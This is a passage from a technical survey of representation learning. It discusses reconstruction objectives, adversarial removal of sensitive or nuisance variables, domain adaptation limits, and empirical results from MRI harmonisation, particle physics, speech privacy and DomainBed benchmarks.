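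Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested this on TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs of objects in 200 classes. They trained a network to recognise the objects using only the directions in which pixels vary most across the collection, which held 90% of the variance, and it was 45% accurate. Accuracy was 55% when they kept only the directions with the least variation, which held 20% of the variance. The effect is much weaker than in the two-feature example, since 45% is still far above chance. The mismatch between variance and usefulness for recognition was greater with backgrounds, higher resolution and more classes, and small for simple pictures without a background.

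Reconstruction need not conflict with the task. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders with the same design on ten classes of objects. One network in each pair learned only to reconstruct the pictures, while the other also learned to predict the class from the code. Both reached the same reconstruction error, but classification accuracy at a given error could range from 50% to almost 90%. A low reconstruction loss is therefore weak evidence that a code is useful for recognition, and adding the right training signal can make the code much more useful with almost no loss of picture quality.

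### A measured case from image generators

Many image generators work on the codes of an autoencoder trained to rebuild pictures, rather than on pixels. SD-VAE, the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, is widely used. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared it with three encoders trained in other ways. MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, SigLIP2 to match pictures with text, and DINOv2 without labels or text. They left these encoders unchanged and trained a decoder for each. The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance between rebuilt and original pictures (lower is better) and the accuracy of a linear classifier at recognising 1,000 classes of objects from the code.

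| Encoder | Distance between rebuilt and original pictures | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |
| MAE-B | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.49 | 84.5% |

SD-VAE's codes contain enough information to rebuild realistic pictures, but a linear classifier recognises the object from them only 8% of the time. *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 5.0% accuracy for SD-VAE and 13.7% for another autoencoder, MAR-VAE. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) also found that the classes were very hard to separate linearly in Stable Diffusion's codes. Among the other three encoders, the one that rebuilt pictures best had the lowest recognition accuracy.

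Unlike in the two-feature example, SD-VAE's codes still contain most of the information about the object, since someone could decode the picture and recognise the object in it. But the information is hard for a simple classifier to use. Whether this counts as a loss depends on the recipient, who may have too few labelled examples to train a more complex one.

The encoders' outputs also differ in size. SD-VAE reduces a 256-by-256-pixel picture to 4,096 numbers, while DINOv2-B produces 196,608, as many as the picture contains. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of the training goal. The paired autoencoders of Balestriero and LeCun are better evidence of that effect because they had the same design.

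A code can also have the opposite problem and hold too little detail. According to *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026), features from recognition networks lack the fine detail needed to rebuild an image, so the results often look worse. This is compatible with the table because the Fréchet distance compares collections of images, and it can be low even if an individual image has the wrong texture or lettering.

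### Tasks that nobody has chosen yet

A developer who publishes a code for unknown tasks faces both problems. The base-rate limit differs by task. An invariant code may lose nothing on a label that is equally common in both groups, but it must lose all information about a label that coincides with S. The best compromise also depends on the task. The three-valued code for the disease puts the unavoidable errors on people coded "unclear", and a different disease would require giving that code to a different set of people.

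Reconstruction is a reasonable substitute for a task, but it influences which information the code keeps. LAFTR used it with some success on insurance records, but it is riskier for images when the later task may depend on a few pixels. When there is no label, Sadeghi and colleagues suggest replacing Dep(Z,Y) with Dep(Z,X), which favors codes that depend on the input in general. The kernel chosen for this measure also determines which differences between inputs count.

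Balestriero and LeCun found that reconstruction can produce more useful codes when parts of the image are hidden and the network is trained to fill them in, which fits MAE's 68% in the table. But the best size and number of hidden patches varied between datasets, and on some simple ones most forms of hiding made the codes less useful. A developer who does not know the task therefore cannot be sure of choosing a form that helps. In Balestriero and LeCun's linear analysis, adding normally distributed noise to the input instead made no difference for any task.

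Fairness guarantees for unknown tasks also depend on the population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* proves that even if a representation gives both groups the same rate of positive decisions for every classifier, the rates can differ once the mix of people changes.

### Finding the cause of a loss

When a cleaned code performs badly on a task with known labels, comparing classifiers for Y can show why. A developer can train them on the original input, on a code of the same size learned without removing S, on the cleaned code, and on the cleaned code together with S.

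If accuracy is already low on the code learned without removal, the code is too small or training preserved the wrong property. In the two-feature example, supplying S would not help because the code does not contain V. A larger code, a different reconstruction loss or some labels for Y might help.

If accuracy drops only after removal and returns when the classifier also receives S, the loss comes from shared information. With the three-valued disease code, supplying the group raises accuracy from 85% to 100% when the groups are the same size. No encoder can recover this accuracy while the predictions remain independent of S, so the developer has to accept the errors or choose a weaker requirement, such as removal within each label class.

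If accuracy stays low even when the downstream model is given the removed variable S as an input, removal has destroyed other information. A smaller weight on the adversary or a different removal method may recover some accuracy without revealing more about S.

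## Removing the domain, the scanner or the speaker

When S is a nuisance, such as the scanner that produced an image, the test of removal is how well a model works on new scanners, rather than how little an attacker can recover. In *domain adaptation*, a developer has labelled examples from a *source domain*, such as an old scanner, and unlabelled examples from a *target domain*, such as its replacement. In *domain generalisation*, the developer has labelled examples from several domains but none from the domain where people will use the model. A common approach to both problems is to treat the domain as S and remove it from the code, often with gradient reversal.

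### The reasoning behind domain adaptation

The usual justification is an upper limit on the target error that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate this limit before showing how it can mislead. Consider all the two-class classifiers that could read the code. Let h be the one that training produces, and let h* be the one with the lowest sum of source and target errors. Call that lowest sum J. Let G be the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the pair disagrees in the source domain and how often it disagrees in the target domain. Then

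target error of h ≤ source error of h + G + J.

1. If h is wrong about a target example, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement in the target domain.
2. By the definition of G, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source domain plus G.
3. When h and h* disagree about a source example, one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

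Adding these up gives the result. (Estimating the terms from samples adds another term, which shrinks as the data grow.)

If the code is independent of the domain, every pair of classifiers disagrees equally often in both domains, so G is zero. Training on labelled source examples reduces the source error. But invariance does not reduce J, which a developer cannot measure without target labels.

### Codes that match the wrong classes

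Suppose half of the patients scanned on each of two machines are ill. The table shows two possible one-bit codes.

| Scan | Correctly matched code | Crosswise code |
|---|---|---|
| Old scanner, ill | 1 | 1 |
| Old scanner, healthy | 0 | 0 |
| New scanner, ill | 1 | 0 |
| New scanner, healthy | 0 | 1 |

Both codes equal 1 for half of the scans from each machine, so both are independent of the scanner. With either code, a classifier that predicts illness when Z = 1 makes no errors on the old scanner. On the new scanner, it makes no errors with the first code and is wrong about every patient with the second. The training loss is the same for both codes. For the crosswise code, J is 1, because a classifier that is right on scans from one machine is wrong on scans from the other. The limit is still valid, but it allows a target error of 100%.

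This is the same exclusive-or as in the earlier code for glasses and smiles. The base rates are equal, so the base-rate limit in the previous section does not explain the failure.

Zhao and colleagues give a version in which the encoder only shifts numbers. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is positive above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is positive below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is right in both domains, so J is zero for classifiers applied directly to the inputs. An encoder that adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs makes both distributions identical, but the positive examples now lie in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any classifier's source and target error rates then add up to 1. If the encoder instead mapped each target input X to 2 − X, the classes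 would line up, but the source error and the adversary's success would be the same as with the first encoder.

When base rates differ between the source and target domains, the base-rate limit also applies, so some errors are unavoidable. Training pushes these errors onto the target domain because the training loss includes only source errors.

Zhao and colleagues also adapted networks between three collections of digit images that differ in how often each digit occurs. In each of the four cases they plotted, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. A developer without target labels would not have seen the decline.

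### Encoders that merge different inputs

In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) object that the limit treats the code as fixed, although training changes it. An encoder can discard information needed in the target domain, which raises J.

This can happen even if the same image would have the same diagnosis on either scanner. The encoder can map many inputs to the same code z, and the probability of illness given z is an average over those inputs. If those inputs occur in different proportions in the two domains, the averages differ.

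In Johansson and colleagues' example, the input is two numbers between −1 and 1, and the label is positive when the second number is positive. The two numbers always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain. The encoder may keep only one of them. Whichever it keeps, the code has the same distribution in both domains and allows perfect predictions in the source. The classifier's target error is 0% if the encoder kept the second number and 100% if it kept the first. No method could determine from the available data which number to keep, because both choices fit the data.

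An encoder that gave every input a different code would avoid this problem but, as explained earlier, could not remove S. Removing the scanner therefore means giving the same code to some scans from different machines, with the risk of matching the wrong scans.

Johansson and colleagues derived their own limit on the target error, with a term for this loss of information. The term is zero when the encoder merges nothing, but it can't be measured without target labels. They suggest using a reconstruction loss to keep it small. A reconstruction loss would not rule out the crosswise code if the decoder also received S, as in a Fader Network, because the code and the scanner together determine whether the patient is ill.

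They also argue that invariance is stricter than necessary. If the source domain includes every kind of example found in the target, ordinary training on the source can work well even when the frequencies differ. To test this, they used handwritten digits as the source and removed one digit after another from the target. The more digits they removed, the worse the adversarially trained networks did on the target. But when they kept the encoder and refitted only the classifier using target labels, the network did almost as well as one trained entirely on the target. The codes still distinguished the digits, so the main problem was that the source classifier mislabeled them. This happens because the encoder has to give some of the remaining digits codes that belong to the missing ones in order to match the source distribution.

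Invariance can help a great deal when each class is equally common in both domains. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results for networks trained on plain digits and tested on digits laid over photographs. Accuracy was above 55% without adaptation, above 80% when training also used unlabelled target images, and above 95% with target labels.

### Brain scans from different machines

Most brain-imaging studies are small, so researchers want to pool scans from several machines. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, trained a network to estimate people's ages from MRI scans while removing information about the scanner from its code. They had 5,508 training scans from UK Biobank, 813 from OASIS and 452 from Whitehall II. Because they knew the ages for scans from every scanner, training would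 correct a crosswise code, which matches young people on one scanner with old people on another and so makes the predictions for one of the scanners badly wrong.

Training repeats three steps. First, the encoder and the age predictor learn to estimate age, with equal weight for each scanner. The adversary then learns to recognise the scanner from the code while the encoder stays fixed. Finally, the encoder learns to push the adversary's output towards equal probabilities for all scanners. Dinsdale and colleagues also tried gradient reversal with two scanners, but the adversary reached only 7.2% accuracy. As explained earlier, accuracy this far below chance means that the code still reveals S.

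When all three scanners were in the training data, removal reduced the classifier's accuracy at identifying the scanner from 98% to 34%, where chance is 33%. This classifier was the adversary itself after further training, so a stronger one might have recovered more information about the scanner. The average error in predicted age fell slightly on UK Biobank, from 3.55 to 3.38 years, and on Whitehall, from 2.62 to 2.56 years. It did not change on OASIS.

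The more important test is a scanner that the network has never seen. The table gives the average error in years.

| Training data | Unseen scanner | Ordinary training | Equal weight per scanner | Equal weight and removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank and OASIS | Whitehall | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |
| UK Biobank and Whitehall | OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| OASIS and Whitehall | UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |

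Removal made a large difference only in the last row. That result is surprisingly good, since it equals the error of the network that had also trained on thousands of UK Biobank scans. The standard deviations are identical too, so the result may be a copying error.

Removal helped more when age and scanner were related. In one experiment, the age ranges in the UK Biobank and OASIS training data overlapped by only ten years, but the test covered all ages. Ordinary training gave errors of 9.7 years on UK Biobank and 13.6 on OASIS. Removing scanner information using all the scans reduced these to 4.2 and 4.3. Using only scans from the shared age range for removal reduced them to 3.9 and 4.0, probably because the adversary could no longer use age as a clue to the scanner.

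In another experiment, Dinsdale and colleagues also tried to remove information about sex, using a dataset arranged so that 80% of the younger people were female and 80% of the older people were male. Training collapsed after about five passes through the data. Training succeeded when they removed the information using a subset in which sex was unrelated to age.

Dinsdale and colleagues also trained a network to outline types of brain tissue. Removing scanner information hardly changed its accuracy when there were labels from both scanners, but helped considerably when few or no OASIS scans had labels. The network had skip connections, and when they applied the adversary only at the narrowest layer, a classifier could still identify the scanner from the final layer with 100% accuracy. They did not compare their method with ComBat, a widely used statistical correction for scanner effects.

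Pominova, Kondrateva and colleagues (2020), in *Fader Networks for domain adaptation on fMRI*, studied a harder task, recognising autism from recordings of brain activity from 352 people at four sites in the ABIDE-II collection. When they trained the classifier and the adversary together, the classifier began to overfit before the adversary had much effect. They therefore trained a Fader Network first, with the site as S, and then trained a second network to predict autism from the sequence of codes for each recording. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

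| Codes | All sites pooled | Site left out of classifier training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.667 | 0.534 |
| Fader Network, slight removal | 0.731 | 0.652 |
| Fader Network, strong removal | 0.692 | 0.597 |

The pooled results are hard to interpret because the share of autistic participants ranged from 29% at one site to 78% at another. Ranking people only by their site's share would give an AUC of 0.71, more than the ordinary autoencoder achieved. A classifier cannot use this shortcut at a new site, so the last column is more informative. Slight removal helped there, but there were only four sites and the scores varied considerably between them (standard deviation about 0.08).

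Strong removal did worse than slight removal. Pominova and colleagues suggest that differences between sites are hard to separate from differences between patients. The base-rate limit may also have contributed, because the share of autistic participants differed between sites.

Large pretrained models still have this problem. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) attributes such models' failures on new brain MRI datasets to their encoding images differently for each dataset.

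### Uncertain conditions in particle physics

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider use classifiers to pick out rare jets (sprays of particles) that could come from an unknown heavy particle. Other collisions at the same moment, called pileup, add energy to the jets and can change the classifier's scores. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ordinary jets pass the classifier's threshold without pileup, and 80 pass with it. Physicists who saw 80 jets pass could not tell whether the extra 30 came from a new particle or from pileup.

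In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) trained a classifier whose score is a *pivot*, a quantity whose distribution does not depend on the nuisance variable S. The adversary tries to predict S from the score alone, so the classifier's inner layers may still contain information about S. The method also works when S is continuous, in which case the adversary outputs a mixture of normal distributions over the values of S.

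For the jets, S recorded whether there was pileup, which averaged 50 extra collisions. Louppe and colleagues required the score to be independent of S only among ordinary jets, because physicists test whether ordinary jets alone could explain the data. They measured success by the expected statistical significance of a discovery, allowing for the uncertainty about pileup. With 1,000 ordinary and 100 unusual jets, the highest significance was about 7 without the adversary and 7.8 with an adversary weight of λ = 10. It fell at λ = 500 because the classifier had lost too much accuracy.

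A less accurate classifier thus gave a more powerful test. Louppe and colleagues could choose λ in a principled way because they knew how the scores would be used and could simulate both conditions. They note that a classifier that takes S as an input would have the most statistical power, but would be hard to build and calibrate.

Making the score independent of one nuisance variable does not protect it from others. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) reports that small changes to the inputs, within known measurement uncertainties, can shift a classifier's performance by a few percent. Ordinary validation does not detect this sensitivity, but training on the altered inputs can reduce it.

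### Speakers the encoder has never heard

A speech recogniser has to work for people who were not in its training data, so S takes a new value whenever someone new uses it. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, tested whether removal carries over to new speakers. They wanted to protect privacy by having an encoder on the user's device send only the code to a server, which would turn it into text. They used gradient reversal against an adversary trained to tell 251 speakers apart.

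They measured leakage in two ways. In the identification test, an attacker picked the speaker from the 251 known ones, so guessing is right 0.4% of the time. In the verification test, a speaker recognition system decided whether two recordings came from the same person. The recordings came from 29 people whose speech was not used to train the encoder. The *equal error rate* is the system's error rate when it rejects true matches as often as it accepts false ones. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower rate means more leakage.

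| Representation | Identification accuracy | Equal error rate | Words transcribed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sound features | 93.1% | 5.7% | not tested |
| Code, no adversary | 46.3% | 23.1% | 10.9% |
| Code, adversary weight 0.5 | 6.4% | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| Code, adversary weight 2 | 2.5% | 19.6% | 12.5% |

The adversary almost prevented identification of the known speakers but made new speakers slightly easier to verify. Ordinary training for speech recognition had done more to hide the new speakers. The removal may have been specific to the 251 training speakers, but the two tests also used different attackers. The identification attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, while the verification system was a leading method trained separately on the codes. In the AutoVC tests described earlier, attackers also chose from a fixed list of speakers, so those tests don't show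 whether removal extends to new speakers.

Removal did not help recognition either. The error rate rose from 10.9% to 12.5% in the transcription test, whose speakers were also new to the encoder. Srivastava and colleagues cite an earlier comparison between removing the speaker from the code and training the encoder to recognise the speaker. Both gave only minor improvements in transcription.

### How invariance compares with ordinary training

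*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, always leaving one domain out for testing. The baseline was empirical risk minimisation, which is ordinary training on all the other domains together.

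A developer without data from the test domain has no clear way to choose λ and other settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three methods: using validation images from the training domains, leaving out each training domain in turn, and using validation images from the test domain, which a real developer would not have. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Validation on training domains | Training domains left out in turn | Validation on the test domain |
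|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL (matches means and covariances of codes) | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD penalty | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| Adversary | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Adversary within each label class | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

Invariant risk minimisation aims to learn a representation on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, and the adversarial methods did slightly worse.

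In Colored MNIST, the relationship between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training, when the researchers chose settings using the test domain. With validation on the training domains, both scored about 52%. A method that can ignore a spurious correlation can therefore still fail in practice, because settings that rely on the correlation score better on the data available for tuning.

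The baseline was stronger than in earlier studies because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, careful tuning and *data augmentation*, which randomly crops, flips and recolours the training images. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. For example, randomly changing the colours makes colour a poor clue to the label, and this method needs no adversary or labels for S.

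Later work has mostly confirmed the result for invariant codes, although other methods have since done better. In *ERM++* (2023), better-tuned ordinary training outperformed the newer methods. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) still calls CORAL the strongest invariance-based method, but reports that combining several trained networks beats ordinary training. On PACS, one of the DomainBed collections, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ordinary training, 83.5% for CORAL and 81.4% for the MMD penalty. Newer methods that do not match the distributions of codes reach 85% to 86%.

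Some gains depend on how much of the network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of two to four percentage points on three datasets when all methods use the same fixed pretrained network. In a test on PACS photographs with the whole network trainable, the new method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for invariant risk minimisation.

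Adversaries do slightly better on data that combine video, sound and other signals. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks under equal conditions for *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements. One of these methods, JAT, uses gradient reversal. With several training domains, it beat ordinary training in all ten average comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.1 percentage points. But much larger gaps remained. In diagnosing motor faults, JAT was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 69.9% for ordinary training and 99.9% for a network trained on the target domain.

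Very large pretrained models leave less room for improvement on the older image collections. Instead of removing domain information, *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gives the classifier a description of the domain, such as "a pencil sketch". This improved accuracy on PACS for most of the pretrained models it tested, but with the largest version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, accuracy was 98.59% with or without the description. That score may not show that the model can handle new domains, because the pretraining data may already have included images from the test domains, as *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) points out. The same paper warns that forcing CLIP's codes to be invariant could make the model forget useful knowledge.
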